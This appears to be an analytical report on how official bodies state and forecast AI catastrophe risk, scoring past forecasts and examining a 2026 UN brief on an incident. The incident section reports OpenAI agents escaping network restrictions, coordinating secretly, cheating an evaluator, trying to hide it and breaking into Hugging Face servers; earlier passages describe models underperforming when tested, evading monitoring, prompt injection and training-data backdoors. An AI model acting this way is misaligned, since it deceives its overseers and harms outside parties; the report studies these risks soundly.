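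A model may hold back during a test, which mainly weakens reassuring results. A low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. A high score is stronger evidence, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks unless it has memorised the answers.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always gets a low score, and a model with it gets a low score by accident 10 per cent of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

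0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

Now suppose that a capable model also recognises the test and deliberately underperforms half the time. It would then get a low score 55 per cent of the time, and the same result would leave the chance at

0.2 × 0.55 ÷ (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12 per cent.

The low score is still some evidence of safety, but the remaining risk is five times as large. The evaluator's position is worse in practice because nobody knows how often models hold back.

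Tests of a model's behaviour, rather than its capabilities, can understate or overstate the risk. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test. It may also misbehave in an obviously staged scenario but not in a real one, so test recognition is a reason for caution about alarming results too.

Evaluators are trying to design tests that detect or prevent this behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, early attempts have reduced it but not eliminated it, and penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to evade the monitoring. The UN panel discusses looking inside the model, for example with a program that learns to recognise dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators would need deeper access to companies' models to do this. Government experts now see mainly the test data that developers choose to share.

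### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The IPCC, which has also had to describe uncertain dangers to governments, uses standard terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 per cent. Authors may base these judgements on statistics, models or expert views. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees.

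The two AI reports do nothing comparable for catastrophe. When Bengio and colleagues call AI "very likely" to have contributed to phishing, they attach no percentage, and the judgement concerns something that has already happened. On loss of control, they trace the experts' disagreement to the three conditions for such a scenario (capability, propensity and opportunity). This helps readers see what the experts would have to settle to agree, but Bengio and colleagues don't say how many experts hold each view or how far apart they are.

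Take an invented panel of ten experts. Each gives a probability that AI will kill at least a million people within five years. Seven say 0.1 per cent, two say 5 per cent and one says 20 per cent. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine their answers:

- The median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 0.1 per cent.
- The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, is about 0.37 per cent.
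- The ordinary mean is (7 × 0.1 + 2 × 5 + 20) ÷ 10, or about 3.1 per cent.

| Method | Probability | Deaths to expect on average, if the catastrophe kills one million | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Geometric mean | 0.37% | 3,700 | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Mean | 3.1% | 31,000 | Extremely unlikely (at most 5%) |

The mean is about thirty times the median, so a government that used the mean would justify about thirty times as much spending on prevention as one that used the median. Saying only that the panel's experts disagree is accurate, but it leaves out that gap.

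The best method depends on what the reader wants to know. The median describes a typical expert, but it would stay at 0.1 per cent even if the most worried expert said 90 per cent. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the correct probability. However, it is very sensitive to a single answer, and would drop to about 1.2 per cent without the expert who said 20 per cent. The geometric mean dampens the extremes, but a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

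A panel that adopted the IPCC's likelihood terms would have to print the numbers beside them. The scale is coarse at the low end, where most estimates of catastrophe lie, so 0.1 and 0.9 per cent get the same label. The panel would also have to call the most worried expert's 20 per cent "unlikely", which sounds reassuring for a one-in-five chance of a million deaths.

### A survey that did ask for numbers

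Researchers outside the two panels have asked AI experts for such numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The core team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

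The team emailed people from a database compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also opened a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track responses only for the 826 people it invited from the database and colleagues' nominations, of whom 163 took part. The other 109 or so participants presumably came through the public form and the networks.

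Three rounds took place, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, could also count.

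Each participant answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
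|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Even with mitigations, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

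These figures are far higher than most people would expect, and there are several reasons not to take them at face value. One is the temptation to add them up. If eighteen risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent.

If either all eighteen catastrophes happened or none did, the chance of at least one would be only 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI-assisted biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". With the survey's actual averages, the combined probability could not be below 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely single catastrophe, but the survey cannot show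 how much higher it is.

The financial threshold of $100 billion is a bigger problem, because it is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The team first planned to use $10 billion but raised the figure after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year. The loss also doesn't seem to have to come from a single event. One participant who rated discrimination by AI systems thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the damage under $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would add up to the threshold for catastrophe without any event that the public would recognise as a disaster.

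The $100 billion threshold is also much lower than the threshold of a million deaths. If the two are equally bad, each death counts for $100,000, whereas US regulators have typically valued a life at around $10 million. An expert thinking mainly of economic damage could therefore give a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a newspaper could report it as a 20 per cent chance of a million deaths. The survey had no question about which kind of harm participants had in mind, so their estimates cannot be separated by type of harm.

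The question may also have pushed the answers up because people who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in each, even where the true probability is tiny. The results for the welfare of AI systems suggest that this happened. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered harm to an AI system, and participants said the question was hard to interpret. The panel still gave this risk at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, as it did the other 23 risks.

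A panel's estimate can also depend heavily on who answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that participants rated the areas they worked on themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 163 people who accepted a tracked invitation gave a risk 20 per cent on average, and that the 663 who did not take part would have said 2 per cent. The average for everyone invited would then be about 5.6 per cent. Nobody knows what the 663 thought, and some may have been more worried than those who answered but too busy to take part.

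The averages are ordinary means, so a minority with very high answers can raise them, as in the invented panel of ten. The researchers report that participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The typical participant may well have given a figure below the published average.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. A percentage means little without the threshold for catastrophe, and most of the difference here could come from using different thresholds, so the tournaments do not refute the survey.

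The survey is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk expect serious harm within five years, but poor evidence that any particular catastrophe has a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The comparison between the two scenarios is somewhat more reliable, because the same people used the same scale for both. Respondents thought ordinary, affordable measures would cut the chance of the worst outcomes from dangerous capabilities or weapons by more than 40 per cent, though they may have had different measures in mind.

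### What a panel gains and loses by giving no number

The survey's difficulties help explain why an official panel might avoid probabilities. Any figure would depend on the threshold, the period, the policies that experts assumed and the method of combining their answers, and people quoting it would leave out most of those details. Some researchers argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to use. Those researchers can work on the same text as colleagues who think catastrophe is likely, as long as it doesn't give a number. A panel that insisted on one would probably lose some of its members or spend its few months of drafting time arguing about the figure.

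A finance ministry comparing AI with floods or pandemics cannot do much with the UN panel's warning of "catastrophic outcomes", because the warning is compatible with a probability of 0.01 per cent and with one of 20 per cent. Readers will tend to assume whichever figure they already believed. The warning also cannot turn out to be wrong, so nobody can use it later to check whether the panel's judgement was good. If the next edition repeats the warning, governments will not be able to tell whether the experts have become more or less worried.

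The people involved do not object to numbers in principle. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities. Six of the report's writers co-authored the Delphi study, as did Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel. Many of the study's co-authors also took part in it as experts, so at least some of the people involved have probably given in private the kind of estimate that is missing from the official texts.

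A panel could publish its members' estimates without endorsing an average. It would define a harm and a date, ask each member privately for a probability, and publish all the answers without names. A minister reading the answers from the invented panel of ten would see seven very low estimates and three much higher ones, and could ask the panel to explain the difference.

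## Official judgements with a date attached, and how they have fared

Neither international panel has said how likely an AI catastrophe is within a stated period. Other official writers have at least dated their predictions, and some of those dates have passed. (The government adviser Matt Clifford's much-quoted remark about two years was not part of an official assessment.) Most of the dated judgements concern what AI will be able to do, and fewer concern harm. The two kinds need separate scores, because someone can badly underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that no disaster follows.

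### The British forecast to 2025

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a set of papers on advanced AI. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the easiest to score. It draws partly on intelligence assessments and leaves out military uses. Its terms for likelihood come from a "probability yardstick", in which "remote chance" means at most 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20, "unlikely" 25 to 35, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" at least 95.

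The only change that the UK government (2023) lists on the main page for the papers is an added report on scenarios, so the web version's update date of April 2025 probably doesn't mean that anybody revised the forecasts with hindsight.

Four of the judgements are clear enough to score. The writers thought it "unlikely" that the pace of development would slow, and it didn't. They thought larger and better language models would "almost certainly" appear, and companies released them. They thought open-source models "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and the open models were still some months behind at the end of that year. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a companion paper from the UK government, made much the same forecast for open models.

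The fourth judgement was that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This was right, but not by a wide margin. In the intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people made the critical decisions. The forecast was also less reassuring than it sounds, because "unlikely" on the yardstick meant a chance of about 30 per cent that AI would fully automate hacking within roughly two years.

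Forecasters often grade such statements with a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If we take the midpoint of each range on the yardstick as the probability, the hacking judgement scores 0.3² = 0.09, and the four judgements average about 0.05. That is a good score, but four questions are very few, and one of them (whether companies would release better models) was easy.

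Most of the other judgements cannot be scored. The paper said that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", but it did not define "large", and "could" stays true whatever happens. It gave a "realistic possibility", or 40 to 50 per cent, that generative AI would speed up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology, which is so close to even odds that no single outcome would count for much against it. It also said there would "almost certainly" be risks that nobody had anticipated, and it is hard to see how that forecast could fail.

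They expected AI mostly to amplify existing dangers, and thought online crime was the most likely and most damaging harm. They also thought that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" still hinder sophisticated physical attacks. Both judgements fit the public record for those years, which consists largely of fraud, sexual imagery and help with intrusions. The ranking of harms is hard to confirm, though, because systematic data on how common and how severe AI-enabled crime is remain limited, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

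### Scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the chief scientific adviser, used scenarios to look further ahead. It wrote five in 2023 to help officials test whether a policy would work in different futures, and published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*.

The scenarios are not forecasts, because even an improbable future could be chosen for being unlike the others. GO-Science picked five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

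GO-Science published the revised edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It again gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could count as evidence against them.

The changes between the two editions show how official expectations have moved. The 2023 set included a future called "AI Disappoints". Its replacement, "Slow Burn", still has progress slowing down, but GO-Science now thinks AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", because companies would find new uses for the systems they already have. The most dangerous scenario, now called "Take-Off", also fell from 4 to 1 on the five-point scale for safety, but this isn't evidence that officials think AI has become less safe. GO-Science says the new score fits the scenario's theme better and reflects its merger with another scenario.

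GO-Science does commit to a few findings. It expects that AI systems in 2030 will work more autonomously than they do now and that a few large companies will still dominate the most advanced development. It also warns that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The warning is striking for a government office, but it has the same weakness as the UN panel's warning of catastrophe.

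### The House of Lords and its three years

In February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it could not rule them out. The report came from a parliamentary inquiry, not an advisory body, but it belongs here because the committee named both a date and a threshold.

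The committee took its threshold from the government's National Risk Register, where a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths and damage in the tens of billions of pounds. Britain has had no publicly known AI-related event on that scale. The judgement covers the three years to February 2027, so about two months remain.

The committee's definition of a catastrophe varies slightly within its text. The summary requires both the deaths and the financial damage, but the chapter on risk uses "and/or". A cyberattack that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would count only under the chapter's definition. The difference hasn't mattered so far, but it could have decided whether the committee was right.

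The committee also thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. It was probably using these terms in their everyday sense, since elsewhere it calls the chance "remote" and the wider concern "exaggerated". As the government's yardstick defines it, "highly likely" would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034, which the committee surely didn't mean.

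The committee called catastrophe "not likely", a phrase that isn't on the yardstick and could mean 30 per cent or 1 per cent.

Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that there were no agreed indicators of catastrophic AI risk like those for pandemics. Without them, only a catastrophe could show the committee to be wrong before its deadline. The committee called the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to publish some.

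### What the international reports expected

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described experts as divided over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It also reported that some experts thought loss of control was likely within several years, while others thought it implausible. This was a fair account of the disagreement, but it covered every possible outcome.

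In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described much the same range of outcomes for AI progress up to 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. This time they also included figures from other researchers, two of which are already out of date.

Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. If that continued, they wrote, agents could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025, the trend would have reached three hours in mid-2027. According to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI reached three hours in April 2026, two months after the report came out.

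The other number concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues cited experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. Todd, who sits on a forecasting panel at the same institute, puts the best score at 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. If the two sets of figures cover the same problems, AI passed the level forecast for 2030 more than three years early, which is a large overshoot. A small one would mean little, because results should exceed a 50 per cent forecast about half the time.

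The error in the task-length forecast came mainly from the choice of trend. The seven-month doubling time is an average for the period since 2019, and progress sped up partway through it. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had themselves reported that the task length at 50 per cent reliability had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, a doubling about every four and a half months. GO-Science's 2026 figures show an even faster rise, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or a doubling about every three months. GO-Science repeats the seven-month figure in the same document, although at that rate 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40 over the same period.

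This does not mean that AI can do most jobs that take several hours. Bengio and colleagues point out that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real software work messy, such as incomplete information, and that many workplaces need more than 80 per cent reliability.

The forecast for computing power will be hard to score even in 2030 because it gives two different figures. In one passage, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. In another, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if present trends continued. At the reported fivefold annual growth, the smaller figure corresponds to three years of growth and the larger to five.

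They also cite a pilot study on whether AI progress could speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20 per cent, while superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, put it at 8 per cent. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

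### The scores

| Capability forecast | Horizon | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development unlikely to slow (UK government, 2023) | 2025 | It did not slow | Right |
| Open models highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones (UK government, 2023) | 2025 | They stayed some months behind | Right |
| AI unlikely to fully automate hacking (UK government, 2023) | 2025 | AI did up to 90 per cent of one intrusion | Right, narrowly |
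| Progress slow, rapid or extremely rapid (International AI Safety Report, 2025) | Coming months and years | Rapid | Too vague to score |
| Software tasks of several hours at 80 per cent reliability (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | 2027 | Three hours by April 2026 | Right as worded, but too slow |
| Even chance of 75 per cent on FrontierMath (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | 2030 | 94 per cent by September 2026 | Wrong, far too slow |
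| Software tasks of several days at 80 per cent reliability (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | 2030 | Ahead of the trend so far | Still running |
| AI systems likely to work more autonomously (GO-Science, 2026) | 2030 | Too early to tell | Still running |

| Harm forecast | Horizon | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online crime the likeliest and most damaging risk (UK government, 2023) | 2025 | Fits the public record, but data are limited | Probably right |
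| Need for physical supplies almost certainly still hinders sophisticated attacks (UK government, 2023) | 2025 | No sign that the obstacle had gone | Right, but an easy forecast |
| Synthetic media could be a large share of online content (UK government, 2023) | 2026 | No definition of "large" | Too vague to score |
| Catastrophe not likely (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024) | February 2027 | None so far | Still running |
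| Existential risk highly likely not to materialise (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024) | February 2034 | None so far | Still running |
| Serious, potentially existential harms could occur (GO-Science, 2026) | 2030 | "Could" fits any outcome | Too vague to score |

Both misses were about capability, and both were in the same direction. Both also came from numbers that Bengio and colleagues took from other researchers, so a panel that reviews existing forecasts will tend to repeat the mistakes in them. The British forecasts of 2023 did better, partly because most of them predicted a direction, which is easier than predicting a score.

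No harm forecast has failed, but most of the clearly testable ones predicted that something rare would not happen, so this record is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems.

When AI capabilities advance faster than forecast, this can also weaken the basis for a harm forecast that still looks correct. The Lords committee relied partly on research suggesting that AI agents could not yet carry out sophisticated hacking largely on their own. By mid-2026, the UN panel was describing models that had found serious flaws in well-defended software. The committee may still be right about the three years to February 2027, but its judgement is not a reliable guide to the three years after that.

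### Why three years without a catastrophe prove little

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through three years without one is

0.99³ ≈ 97 per cent.

If the true risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 99.7 per cent. Three quiet years are what almost anyone would expect in either case, so they barely help to tell the two apart. A person who began by thinking the two risks equally plausible should afterwards give the higher one a probability of

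0.970 ÷ (0.970 + 0.997) ≈ 49.3 per cent,

which is hardly a change from 50. Even a risk of 10 per cent a year would only fall from 50 to about 42 per cent in the same comparison.

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 63 per cent, because a lower risk would produce three such years more than one time in twenty. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 50 per cent only after 69 years.

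A risk of 1 per cent a year would justify about ten times as much spending on prevention as a risk of 0.1 per cent.

These sums also assume that the risk stays the same, but the systems change every few months. If the risk started at an invented figure of 0.25 per cent a year and doubled annually, the chance of a catastrophe would be under 2 per cent in the first three years and about 13 per cent in the next three. Getting through the first three years without a catastrophe would be evidence mainly about systems that people no longer used.

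The same reasoning is a problem for those who warn of catastrophe. If three years without one can't show that the risk is low, they can't show that it is 1 per cent either, and anyone who gives that figure needs other evidence. Smaller incidents are the obvious source, since they happen often enough to count.

### Keeping up between editions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was finished in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It was too late to rewrite the chapters, so Bengio, as chair, added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments, but it left them to work out which assessments were affected.

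In October 2025, nine months after the main report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first supplement, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*. They wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. They also revised the account of where progress was coming from. Developers had previously relied mainly on building larger models, but the recent gains came largely from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answered.

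In the new results, the best models solved over 60 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has thousands of expert-level questions in more than a hundred fields, was about 26 per cent, while models from early 2024 had scored below 5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues drew cautious conclusions from these scores. Some models had apparently memorised SWE-bench problems during training. In a simulated software company, the best agents finished only 30 per cent of 175 workplace tasks, and overall employment and wages had hardly changed. The update did report more reason for concern about biological weapons and about models that recognise when someone is testing them.

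It also cited a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient. Evidence from 2026 on AI's ability to find software flaws suggests that this will prove right, although the same ability helps defenders.

A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported mixed news on safeguards. The number of AI companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input were succeeding less often, but they still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. Researchers had also found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could create a hidden weakness in a model, whatever its size.

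The Second Key Update also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed models and that the gap had shortened. GO-Science later estimated the gap at around three months. The British prediction in 2023 that open models would not take the lead was right, but a dangerous ability in a closed model may now be freely available within months. Methods for making models forget harmful knowledge offer little protection, since users can reverse them by retraining a model on fewer than a hundred examples.

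The updates shortened the delay but did not remove it. In the full report of February 2026, the most capable systems had a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks of just over two hours. According to GO-Science, the figure for that month was 12 hours. Because of three rounds of review and a December cut-off, an important number was about six times too low on the day of publication. Printing the month of measurement beside each such figure would at least show readers how old it is.

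### How other forecasters did

Like the official writers, most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored about eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

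| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at 80 per cent reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
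| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

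Todd's explanation for the errors also fits the errors in the official judgements. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's estimates fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the next equivalent step is to 8 per cent, not 6.

Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would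 earn. Its figure was $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

Todd's ranking is good evidence of who forecast those eighteen months well, but weaker evidence of whose forecasts to trust next. A single burst of progress would raise test scores, task lengths and revenue together, so the forecasts were not independent tests. In such a period, whoever habitually predicts the fastest progress will rank high, and a slowdown could reverse the order. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, whether or not it comes.

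Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Like the official writers, they predicted what would happen in the wider world more accurately than what AI would be able to do.

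## The UN panel's brief on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026, the UN panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The panel released it only ten weeks after the attack, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

### What happened

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, with restricted network access. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they got past the restrictions, communicated with one another, cheated an automated evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps.

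The most detailed account of the July events comes from three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate, two from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

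A mistake in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they acted as if the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

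According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached credentials and some internal data. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI took a week to realise its own agents were behind the attack. The company later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

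Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity on the board declined over the next two days. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore have subsided before anyone at OpenAI understood what it was.

### The evidence the panel had

The panel used the METR investigation, wider research and disclosures by both companies. OpenAI's 37-page technical report and METR's 91-page analysis both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left the panel 26 days to use them.

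Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they point out in the text. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also admit they worried that a report companies disliked would discourage others from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

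Their candour is reassuring, but accident investigators do not usually work on these terms. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under a copy of the report titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wanted full editorial independence and the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

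The outside investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the panel had to rely on OpenAI's disclosures for both. The basic facts are probably sound, since a company has little reason to invent a break-in on its own servers. But the gap matters a good deal for the brief, because the training incidents are an obvious place to look for how the agents came to behave as they did.

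### What the panel infers from one incident

Yoshua Bengio's central argument in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an AI system had occurred that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The conditions are that the system has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it and operates in surroundings that do not prevent it from doing so. Researchers had warned of this combination for years.

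The conditions closely match the three in the *International AI Safety Report* (capability, propensity and opportunity). When that report came out in February, nearly all the evidence for them came from staged experiments. The July incident is stronger evidence, because Hugging Face's servers were real and nobody had scripted the attack. Bengio's contrast with a laboratory goes slightly too far, though, because the agents were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. An agent told to break into software is presumably more likely to break into the wrong software than one booking a flight.

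The panel also explains how training can produce such behaviour. Developers reward an agent for passing tasks. In *reward hacking*, the agent collects the reward without doing the task as the developers intended. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that assigns the reward. The July agents engaged in reward hacking and attempted reward tampering.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. Under the panel's definition, it arguably did for several days, since it could hardly constrain an attack it did not know its agents were carrying out. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, it did not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The panel calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control but does not say whether OpenAI lost control.

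A single incident can prove that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If that means at least 20,000, then at most about 6 per cent of them used the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. These figures should not be read as rates of misbehaviour, because the agents did not act independently, and the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The agents read the same messages, and in a random sample of thirty, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent.

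Bengio responds to this worry that the incident was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals", and other cases support him. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Four days before the brief came out, OpenAI described six more incidents in its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The July incident was therefore probably not a freak event. But a list of failures leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot give a failure rate either.

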